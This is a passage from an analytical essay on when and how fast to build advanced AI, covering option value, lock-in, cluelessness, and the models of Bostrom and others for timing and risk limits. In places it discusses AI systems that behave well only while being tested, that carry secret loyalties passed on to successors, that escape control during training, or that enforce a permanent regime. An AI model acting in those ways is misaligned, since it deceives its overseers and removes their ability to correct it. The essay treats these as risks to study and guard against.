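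Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that there will never be one. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming at some point, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. After t quiet years the probability is:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ₀ is 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. If no disaster occurs, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The planner starts with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. She adds another industry only when its extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that industry might be unable to escape.

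Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries can't switch back to the old technology and that damages range from one to five times an industry's output. If output from the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly partly because they assume that it does more damage when something goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. In industries where the damage would be small compared with output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

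Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A consequentialist developer would have to count all of the damage.

The 40 and 60 years are not advice about when to build advanced AI, because the model concerns the spread of a technology that already exists. It also measures all damage in units of output, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge may not suit an existential risk. And the model's planner learns from years without a disaster even if nobody uses the technology. A decade in which nobody built advanced AI would be free of AI catastrophes whether or not the technology was safe, so the developer would have to learn from research instead.

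Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn about AI's harms. If they can discover the harms only by using AI, learning generally favours faster adoption. In the 2024 manuscript of the paper, Gans considers a planner who chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the harm more likely to show.

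To see how this works, suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 26% chance that AI also does damage of 4 in each period. The planner gives second-period results 90% of their full weight. In the first period she expects 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so if she could learn nothing she shouldn't adopt AI at all. But full use reveals whether the harm is real. If she can withdraw AI, she will keep it only if it proves safe, which has a probability of 74%, and her expected total is:

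−0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 1 ≈ 0.63

She should therefore adopt it fully at once. But if she can't withdraw it, full adoption loses about 0.08 over the two periods, while half adoption gains about 0.12. With half adoption, she can expand if no harm appears, and she bears only half the damage if it does.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which people find out about harms without using AI. The table shows his results for the first period, relative to a world in which nobody learns anything.

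| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile on present evidence; otherwise it may pay to adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile on present evidence; otherwise no change |

Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that people have more reason to develop some land if that is the only way to learn, but they asked whether it is the only way and how much development is needed. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual argument for waiting can fail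 when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

Developers of advanced AI can learn both by examining a design in the laboratory and by running it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed them how a swarm of agents could behave in use, and they could act on what they learned only because the attack did little damage. The argument for learning by use therefore supports running weaker systems whose failures people can survive, but those systems are informative only if they fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

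For the example developer, with a perfect test and a cost of 2, waiting is still better than building now if the test itself has less than about a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Risk aversion and precaution

Option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. Fisher's formula doesn't assume this preference, and the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model delays without it. When there is nothing to learn, option value disappears, but a risk-averse person may still refuse the gamble.

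Option value can even bring a cautious person closer to building. Suppose another developer rates the present at 90 because it is less willing to gamble with the world as it is. If it expected to learn nothing, it should hold, since building is worth only 85. A perfect test would be worth more than either, even at a cost of 2:

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 90 − 2 = 96.5

The test gives this developer an 85% chance of finding out that it can build safely, which it would never learn if it refused outright.

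Option value also differs from the precautionary principle. According to Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), international organisations promoted that principle as more risks emerged that scientists were still learning about, and existing theory offered no satisfactory rules for managing them. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a version close to option value, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which society gives something up to preserve the status quo and stay flexible while it gathers information.

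The option value formula shows the most a developer should give up to keep the choice open. For the example developer, this is 9 if the test is perfect, and 4.5 if it catches half of unsafe designs and raises no false alarms. If waiting meant giving up 10, the developer should build now, even though a catastrophe would be irreversible. The strongest form of the precautionary principle sets no limit on how much to give up.

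## Which futures a choice closes, and who would choose later

The option value formula assumes that whoever holds back now will also make the later choice, with the same aims and better information. A developer can't count on that. By the time it finishes its tests, it may have a new board, or a government may have taken over the project, and the people in charge may have different aims.

Suppose the example developer waits and runs its perfect test, at the usual cost of 2, but there is a probability w that the choice meanwhile passes to people who will build whatever the test shows. If the design is unsafe, they cause a catastrophe just as if nobody had tested it:

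EV(wait and test) = 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (1 − w) × 60 − 2 = 92 − 9w

Waiting still beats the 85 from building now if w is below about 78%.

Besides ignoring a test, these people might use a safe design to make their own rule permanent, in a future worth 50 instead of 100. If they did, waiting would be worth 92 − 51.5w, and the developer should wait only if w is below about 14%. That limit assumes that building now would keep such people out of power. If they were just as likely to seize a system built today, building now would be worth 85 − 42.5w, and the limit would return to 78%. The developer therefore has to estimate how much waiting changes who will be in charge.

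### How advanced AI could fix the future in place

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that later people cannot change. Until now, rulers have died, their heirs have disagreed with them, and officials have drifted away from the founders' aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could end all three.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their argument in steps. It describes a single dominant power that wants to keep its constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It gives this AGI control of the police and the army, whose robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can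 destroy them all. The working copies may drift as they learn, so the power regularly reloads the original to check them, as if American judges could question James Madison himself. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could inspect the other's systems.

Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. People who stop ageing could hold power indefinitely, and a zealot who could edit his own mind might make himself unable to doubt his religion. Parents might choose their children's values, and developers will certainly choose many of the values of AI systems. If moral progress depends on new generations taking a fresh look at moral questions, even a free society could end that progress by designing successors who agree with its views.

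Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in more broadly, as an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This definition includes a dictator who could change his mind but never will. It also makes lock-in a matter of degree. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

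The evidence for lock-in is thin, which gives a developer some reason to doubt it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century, and admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* makes a weaker objection, that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. A billion years is as long as the whole future in Bostrom's simple example, and a bad regime that lasted that long would be about as bad as a permanent one.

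The argument also assumes that the dominant power can give an AGI exactly the goal it wants and keep that goal from changing. A developer that doubts this is possible should worry less about someone locking in their chosen values and more about AI systems with aims that nobody chose.

### What closes if nobody builds

Declining to build doesn't keep every future open, because other disasters can close some of them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that a pandemic or a nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies than to kill everyone. The survivors might rebuild, but perhaps with worse values. Nobody understands well why the last few centuries brought so much social progress, so nobody can be confident it would start again. The survivors might also develop AGI in an arms race,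 amid war and scarcity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-run value of preventing extinction. If advanced AI would help people prevent them, a developer that never builds it gives up that protection.

The other danger is that someone worse builds advanced AI first. According to MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, if AI keeps improving itself rapidly, whoever controls the result might become something like a world government. A cautious company that stopped building could leave that position to a rival who wants it.

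But the company should also ask whether it is itself the worse actor. MacAskill thinks the world would be much more likely to end up autocratic if a single company or country developed superintelligence without extensive checks on its power. One risk he describes is that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one leader. He recommends security strong enough to limit what even senior executives can do with the systems. If an executive sees a reason to build quickly because he believes only he can be trusted with advanced AI, his colleagues have a reason to want those limits.

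### Survival first, then reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity keep its future open by first reaching "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Humanity should then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Most people would get on with their lives during this time. Humanity would need to be confident enough of the broad direction before each irreversible step, but Ord doesn't require it to settle every question in ethics.

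The strategy appeals to a consequentialist who is unsure what is good. Our ancestors were confident about moral views that now disgust us, and we have no special reason to think that moral learning stops with us. Spending a few centuries on reflection would sacrifice little on the impersonal view, but on a person-affecting view, everyone who counts could die before it ended, unless medical progress could continue in the meantime.

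It is less clear how anyone would bring about the Long Reflection. Someone would have to restrain every government, company or group of settlers that wanted to act sooner. Overcoming Bias complains that MacAskill, who favours something similar, wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A power that strong could also make its own values permanent. Forethought accepts that plans for one leading project carry this danger, and prefers a country in which several companies share power, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world. No single developer can create any of these, but it can avoid making them harder to create.

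### Would later people use the option well?

Ord puts survival first partly because extinction ends all choice. If people survive and the future looks bad, they can still change course. Some advocates go further and say we don't need to know whether the future will be good before we protect it, since our descendants can always stop if it turns out badly.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine this argument for the case of settling space, which could spread happiness or suffering on an enormous scale. Later people might understand better than we do whether to go. But to refuse for moral reasons, they would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, the will to give up the profits, and enough coordination that nobody went anyway. If they fell even slightly short on any of these, they would not use the option to refuse.

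People capable of all this would probably have settled space in a decent way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, including misaligned AI, and such rulers won't stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful people control six out of ten possible futures, and settling space would be a mistake in one of the six. In that one, they notice and stay home. In the other four, indifferent rulers settle space, with terrible results. The option to stop has prevented one bad future out of five. Its value is also small in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model, where it adds 0.07 given 90% confidence that the future is worth between −0.9 and 0.9.

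*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects similar replies from writers whose main concern is to prevent suffering. Lukas Gloor argues that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, they will already have averted most of the bad futures, and that the worst ones come about when events become irreversible before compassionate people have any say. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave Earth before humanity has reflected together, the distances between their civilisations may prevent them from ever coordinating.

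Even reflection under human control may not reassure someone with unusual values. A reader of the same essay remarks that the argument works best when the person making it will also be the one choosing later, because humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what he would. Even after long thought, some people might accept immense suffering for the sake of even greater happiness, or endorse savage punishment.

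These replies refute the claim that survival by itself insures us against terrible futures. They don't show that extinction would be better, and Gloor still thinks option value adds quite a bit to the case for preventing it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing it for other reasons. They expect future people to promote what we would value on reflection far more often than to work against it, and they think that if humanity died out, another civilisation might settle space with values further from our own.

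If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking even odds for both as a rough estimate, the chance that it stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter of what it first seems.

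The example developer faces a much smaller question. If it waits a year for a test, its own staff, or people much like them, will probably read the results, so the doubts about distant descendants hardly apply. Those doubts do apply to a developer that hopes a pause will lead to wiser governance of AI but does nothing to bring that about.

### Surviving with most of the value missing

Even if humanity survives and nobody suffers terribly, it may get only a small part of what it could have had. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "surviving", which means avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which is how good the future is if we survive. He puts the chance of surviving at close to 80%, and the value of the future if we do at close to 10% of the best feasible one. With those numbers, removing every threat to survival would gain 0.2 × 10%,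 or 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

In general, if S is the chance of surviving and F the fraction of the best feasible value we get if we do, the problem of flourishing is larger than the problem of survival by a factor of:

S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F)

The factor is 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%, but 1 when both are 80%, so the conclusion depends heavily on MacAskill's pessimism about F. He believes the best futures are a narrow target, and that a world that looks like utopia to us could be worth very little next to them. Someone who would be content with long, free and happy lives for everyone can reject that view and put F much higher. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* finds his central argument surprisingly robust but criticizes the series for often speculating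 too much about how the future will go.

MacAskill himself acknowledges another weakness in the figure of 36, since it compares only the sizes of two problems and nobody knows how much people can achieve by working on flourishing. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

For the example developer, removing the 15% risk of catastrophe would raise the value of building from 85 to 100. Making a safe transition 18% better without reducing the risk would do about as much, since 0.85 × 118 is about 100. If sharing control of its systems with outside bodies would improve the transition, the developer might gain as much from a year of negotiating over control as from a year of safety research. A technically safe launch that leaves one executive unaccountable could lose as much value as a large increase in risk would.

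MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that proves to be. He prefers this to aiming at one particular utopia because we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could thrive, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia resembles Ord's existential security but requires more than safety, so a secure world government with a single official morality would not qualify.

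### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a developer can't leave every question about how to govern the world to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its makers intend. They agree that it could solve some of our problems, but think others will arrive too early for it to help or will need work beforehand.

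MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human judgement and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the situation to one where technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

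A problem can be left to superintelligence only if it won't become urgent before superintelligence arrives and can still be solved afterwards. A new biological weapon may appear before then. Waiting may also lose the chance to agree on sharing power, because people accept fair terms more readily while nobody knows who will win. Forethought argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same either way, so the argument assumes that each extra slice is worth less than the last. That is plausible for nearly everyone except someone who wants all the power there is.

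Early decisions also set precedents. We can take a very long time to work out the best use of distant galaxies, but only if nobody claims them first, so a rule against claiming them has to be in place before anyone can reach them. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space law now that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and hardly anyone has an interest in opposing such a clause yet.

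It also matters who gets the superintelligent advice and what kind they get. An adviser that flatters an ambitious president may leave the world worse off than no adviser, but one that pushes back might make him govern better. Developers settle much of this by how they train the system and whom they allow to use it, so a developer that puts off every moral question until it has a superintelligence to ask will already have answered some of them.

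### If nobody can compare the long-run effects

Everything so far assumes that we can know something about which long-run futures an act makes more likely. James Lenman doubts this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who is later born, so we can foresee only a tiny part of its effects. Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide us.

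The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great benefactor. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for cases like the bandit's, but not for cases where there are systematic reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Building advanced AI looks like one of those cases. Waiting a decade might bring better safety methods and wiser laws, or a war and a more ruthless government, and these possibilities don't cancel out merely because we can't compare them.

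Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), considers people so uncertain that representing their beliefs takes many sets of probabilities, all compatible with the evidence. On one plausible rule, an act is wrong only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every set. This rule can permit almost anything. Suppose the example developer can't narrow w, the chance that reckless people take over during the wait, more tightly than 10% to 90%. Waiting is then worth between 83.9 and 91.1, while building now is worth 85 if it would keep those people out. Each act is better for some values of w in that range, so the rule permits both.

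The advice to keep your options open does better in one kind of case, where waiting loses nothing and the same person, with the same aims, will choose again knowing more. Waiting is then never worse than choosing now, however little she knows about the distant future, because option value is never negative, whichever set of probabilities she uses.

A developer can come fairly close to meeting those conditions over a few months, but not over centuries, because other people will be choosing by then and the waiting will have effects that nobody can estimate. The advice to keep options open is therefore weakest for the most ambitious plans, including the Long Reflection. A defender of those plans needs some evidence that later people will choose better, and the formula doesn't provide it.

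Some consequentialists set aside the effects they can't compare and decide based on the rest. That would give the developer an answer, but if the distant future matters as much as Bostrom's figures suggest, the effects the developer ignores could be far larger than the ones they count. This unresolved problem is a reason to favour acts whose effects the developer can watch and correct, though a weaker one than many advocates of caution suppose.

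### Who could reverse it, at what cost, until when

A developer can apply this by asking who could reverse any step it plans, what reversing it would take, and when it would be too late. The table gives answers for five common steps.

| Act | Who could reverse it | At what cost | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The developer | The money spent on training | Someone steals the model, or it escapes control |
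| Using it internally for AI research | The developer, if it can still check the work | Slower research, and redoing work it no longer trusts | Later systems depend on work that nobody can check |
| Selling access | The developer | Lost income and disrupted customers | A user does lasting harm, or society can't manage without the service |
| Publishing its weights | Nobody | No price would be enough | The first download |
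| Halting | The developer, or whoever imposed the halt | Lost time, staff and lead, and deaths that AI might have prevented | The team disperses, or a rival makes its own position permanent |

Training seems like the easiest step to undo as long as the model stays contained, because a developer can delete a model that it has never used. But a system capable enough to break out during training could make the step irreversible before anyone had decided to use it. Even after deleting the model, the developer keeps what it learned, and rivals who hear of its success may copy the method.

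Internal use of AI deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, even though no customer is involved and the developer can switch the system off at any moment. If AI does most of the research, the staff may gradually lose the ability to judge it. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass that loyalty on to its successors, which would keep it even if the developer stopped the original model. Forethought recommends keeping human decisions essential to the research even as AI speeds it up. This slows the work but preserves the developer's ability to turn back.

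The developer can withdraw paid access within minutes, but a customer who has already used the system to design a pathogen will still have the design. Being able to withdraw access therefore protects people less when the system is stronger, because a single use of a stronger system may do permanent harm before anyone notices.

Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, permanently gives up control of the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards. Publishing still has an advantage, because many owners are harder to dominate than one, and a developer whose main fear is permanent autocracy may value that highly. Before publishing, the developer should be confident that no one could use the model to cause a catastrophe, because it can't take the weights back if later evidence shows it was wrong.

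Halting is usually reversible, but it becomes harder to reverse with each month. A developer can preserve its ability to restart by keeping its team together on safety research. A legal halt is harder to lift, but making it explicitly temporary can help. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation would bind the next. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first worldwide satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. According to Forethought, this arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

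If nobody renews the decision when it expires, a developer under a halt starts building, while a developer with permission to build stops. A developer that can restart more easily than it can undo a launch should therefore put the expiry date on its permission to build.

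## How long to wait and how much risk to accept

A developer that decides to wait must also decide how long. Another year of safety work makes a launch less likely to end in catastrophe, but people whom advanced AI might have saved will die in the meantime, and a war or pandemic might prevent a good outcome. While the risk from AI is high, the added safety usually outweighs the harm of waiting. Once researchers have removed most of the risk, another year of work reduces it much less.

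### The basic timing rule

The simplest model of this choice, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own, assumes that the developer cares only about reaching a safe transition. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or disaster from causes other than advanced AI. The chance of surviving t years of waiting is e^(−mt). If p(t) is the risk of catastrophe from a launch after t years, the overall chance of success is:

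W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting raises this chance as long as the probability of a safe launch grows each year by a percentage greater than the annual background hazard. Suppose a year's work would raise that probability from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of 5%. The developer should wait if the hazard is below about 5% a year and launch if it is higher.

Now suppose that safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate g. A further year removes about g × p of risk, and loses about m × (1 − p) through the background hazard. The best moment to launch is when these are equal:

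g × p = m × (1 − p)

p = m/(g + m)

The table applies this to a launch that would carry a 30% risk today. The risk falls at a rate of 20% a year, so it halves every three and a half years.

| Background hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success today | Chance of success at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 11% | 5 years | 70% | 79% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 20 years | 70% | 97% |

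An annual hazard of 2.5% gives a person 40 more years of life on average, so it suits someone who counts only people alive today. A hazard of 0.1% suits someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying itself by means other than AI. The two can agree about everything to do with AI and still want launch dates 15 years apart. If the developer waited 20 years, the average living person's chance of benefiting would fall to about 60%, which is worse than launching today.

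The rule tolerates more risk when safety research is slow. With a hazard of 2.5%, halving g from 20% to 10% raises the acceptable risk from 11% to 20%. If g is zero, the developer should launch whatever the risk, because waiting never makes the launch safer and a constant background hazard is certain to strike eventually. A developer should be suspicious of its own pessimism about safety research, since that pessimism gives it a reason to launch sooner.

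The rule assumes that the developer knows both the risk and the rate of progress, that all safe transitions are equally good, and that no rival launches in the meantime. It also covers only the next moment. If safety research is slow now but will speed up in three years, a developer that follows the rule may launch just before waiting becomes worthwhile.

It also gives no value to life before the launch, which is easy to correct. The example developer rates the present at 60 and a safe transition at 100, and its risk today is 15%. Again leaving out the rival, suppose that the risk falls at 20% a year and the background hazard is 2.5%. If the 60 is spread evenly over the years people would live without advanced AI, the value of launching after t years is:

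V(t) = 60 × (1 − e^(−mt)) + 100 × e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

The developer should then launch when:

p = (1 − 60/100) × m/(g + m) ≈ 4.4%

It reaches that level after about six years, and the plan is worth 90.5, compared with 85 for building now. The two moral views behind the 60 require different hazards, but calculating each view with its own hazard and then combining them gives almost the same date. The developer would launch after about 20 months under the person-affecting view alone, with 1,400 years of life, and after 17 years under the impersonal view alone.

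### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom builds a similar model for people alive today, whose yearly chance of death is again 1/40 before a launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after a safe one (m₁). If the risk of launching falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives some of his results.

| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
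|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

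The risk can still be high at the end of a short delay. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone following Bostrom's formula would launch after almost nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

The delays also depend on a simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of everyone alive. The rate is low because most people are young or middle-aged, and it will rise for people now alive as they grow old. Over a wait of a few years, then, the losses are about a third of what Bostrom assumes. At an annual death rate of 0.8%, a developer facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about ten years, not eight months. The same correction would delay the example developer's launch from six years away to about eleven. Even someone who counts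 only living people therefore has more reason to wait than Bostrom's table suggests.

Bostrom also adds a discount rate, which usually lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a launch is centuries of life in the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is once more to launch now. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner, because an impatient person dislikes putting off a much better life.

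In a version that combines this discount rate, a doubling in quality and moderate risk aversion, the optimal risk at launch depends far more on the speed of safety research than on the initial risk. If research halves the risk every year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 4%, whether it started at 5% or 99%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to about 21%, for any starting risk of 50% or more. A developer may therefore do more good by speeding up its safety research than by calculating its launch date more precisely.

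### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant pace. Until someone builds advanced AI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as the easier problems run out.

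He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, and by 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause before launching it is as follows.

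| Initial risk | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years |

Across Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is very often exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when he assumed the two fast phases would end. Nobody has measured how long such phases would last. The model therefore gives a developer a reason to pause while safety research is going unusually well, but not to plan on a particular number of months.

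Bostrom finds that a developer who can also build the system sooner often should. With the same five-year schedule and an initial risk of 20%, it would do best to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is the most questionable advice in his paper, because the developer would give up five years of ordinary safety research for a burst of progress that may not come, and would have to stop just when it had the most to gain by continuing.

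The wait may become more dangerous too. Systems just short of AGI could set off a war or spread the ability to make biological weapons. If this doubled the yearly death rate during the pause, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would fall from 2.2 years to 1.3. If better medicine instead lowered the yearly death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3.

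A medical breakthrough would change the best date as soon as people expected it. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that near-AGI systems could reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

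### Tests instead of a date

All these models assume that the developer knows how dangerous its system is. In another version, Bostrom supposes that the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test whenever their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

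Even such a crude test is informative. The seven figures average 50%. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. The risk falls because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. If the system fails its first test, the average rises to about 80%.

The best plan is then a policy for what to do after each possible series of results. In the scenario where the system is five years away and safety research is slow, a developer following the best policy would pause for an average of 1.1 years if the true risk was 1% and 5.5 years if it was 99%. A developer who had to set the date in advance would wait 1.3 years in both cases.

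Testing can lead to an earlier and riskier launch. In one scenario, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still do better on average because they no longer wait years for a system that was already safe enough. The gains are small, at most 3.6% in expected utility. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive.

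He also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail, but real tests might not work that way. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. No finite set of tests can cover every situation the system will meet in use. Testing is also dangerous if the system is good at manipulating people, because staff need access to it to run the tests. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing, a pass could be a reason to worry more. A developer should therefore check whether its tests catch systems it has deliberately made deceptive before it uses the results to justify an earlier launch.

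### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If it exempts national security, work may move from companies to militaries, which would be less open and perhaps less skilled at making systems safe. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models, AI could suddenly become much more capable when the pause ends, which may be more dangerous than steady progress.

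A temporary pause could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always wants one more minute. The people in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then their successors may have their own reasons for delay.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, which may not be enough time for the safety work. A government can impose a longer pause, but it may keep it in force too long. An international ban could last even longer, and if countries enforced it tightly, development could not continue anywhere.

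This list gives possible harms without probabilities, so it doesn't show that pauses are bad on balance. Bostrom himself mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might still increase funding for safety research. A developer can use the list to design its own pause, by stating beforehand what it wants to learn, keeping its safety staff at work and setting a date to reconsider.

### A fixed limit on risk

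Many people would rather set a limit on risk than calculate when to build advanced AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept that much risk because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

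Häggström gives no figure of his own for acceptable risk, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he believes is well into double digits in percent. He shows how hard it is to derive such a figure from expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, a great many for one commercial product. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. He distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he takes the 8,000 seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive.

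His main warning is about applying the limit to one release at a time. A company that accepts a 2% risk for this year's model will presumably accept it again for the next one, and its competitors may do the same. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases, the chance that one of them has caused extinction is:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, assuming that every release is equally risky and that surviving one gives no evidence about the next. If the releases resemble each other, each success should make us somewhat more confident, and the total risk would be lower. But a developer can't count on that when each model is more capable than the last. Aaronson's 2% limit was for the continued development of AI as a whole, so it covers every company's releases combined, and a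 developer whose own releases reach 2% leaves no room for risk from anyone else's.

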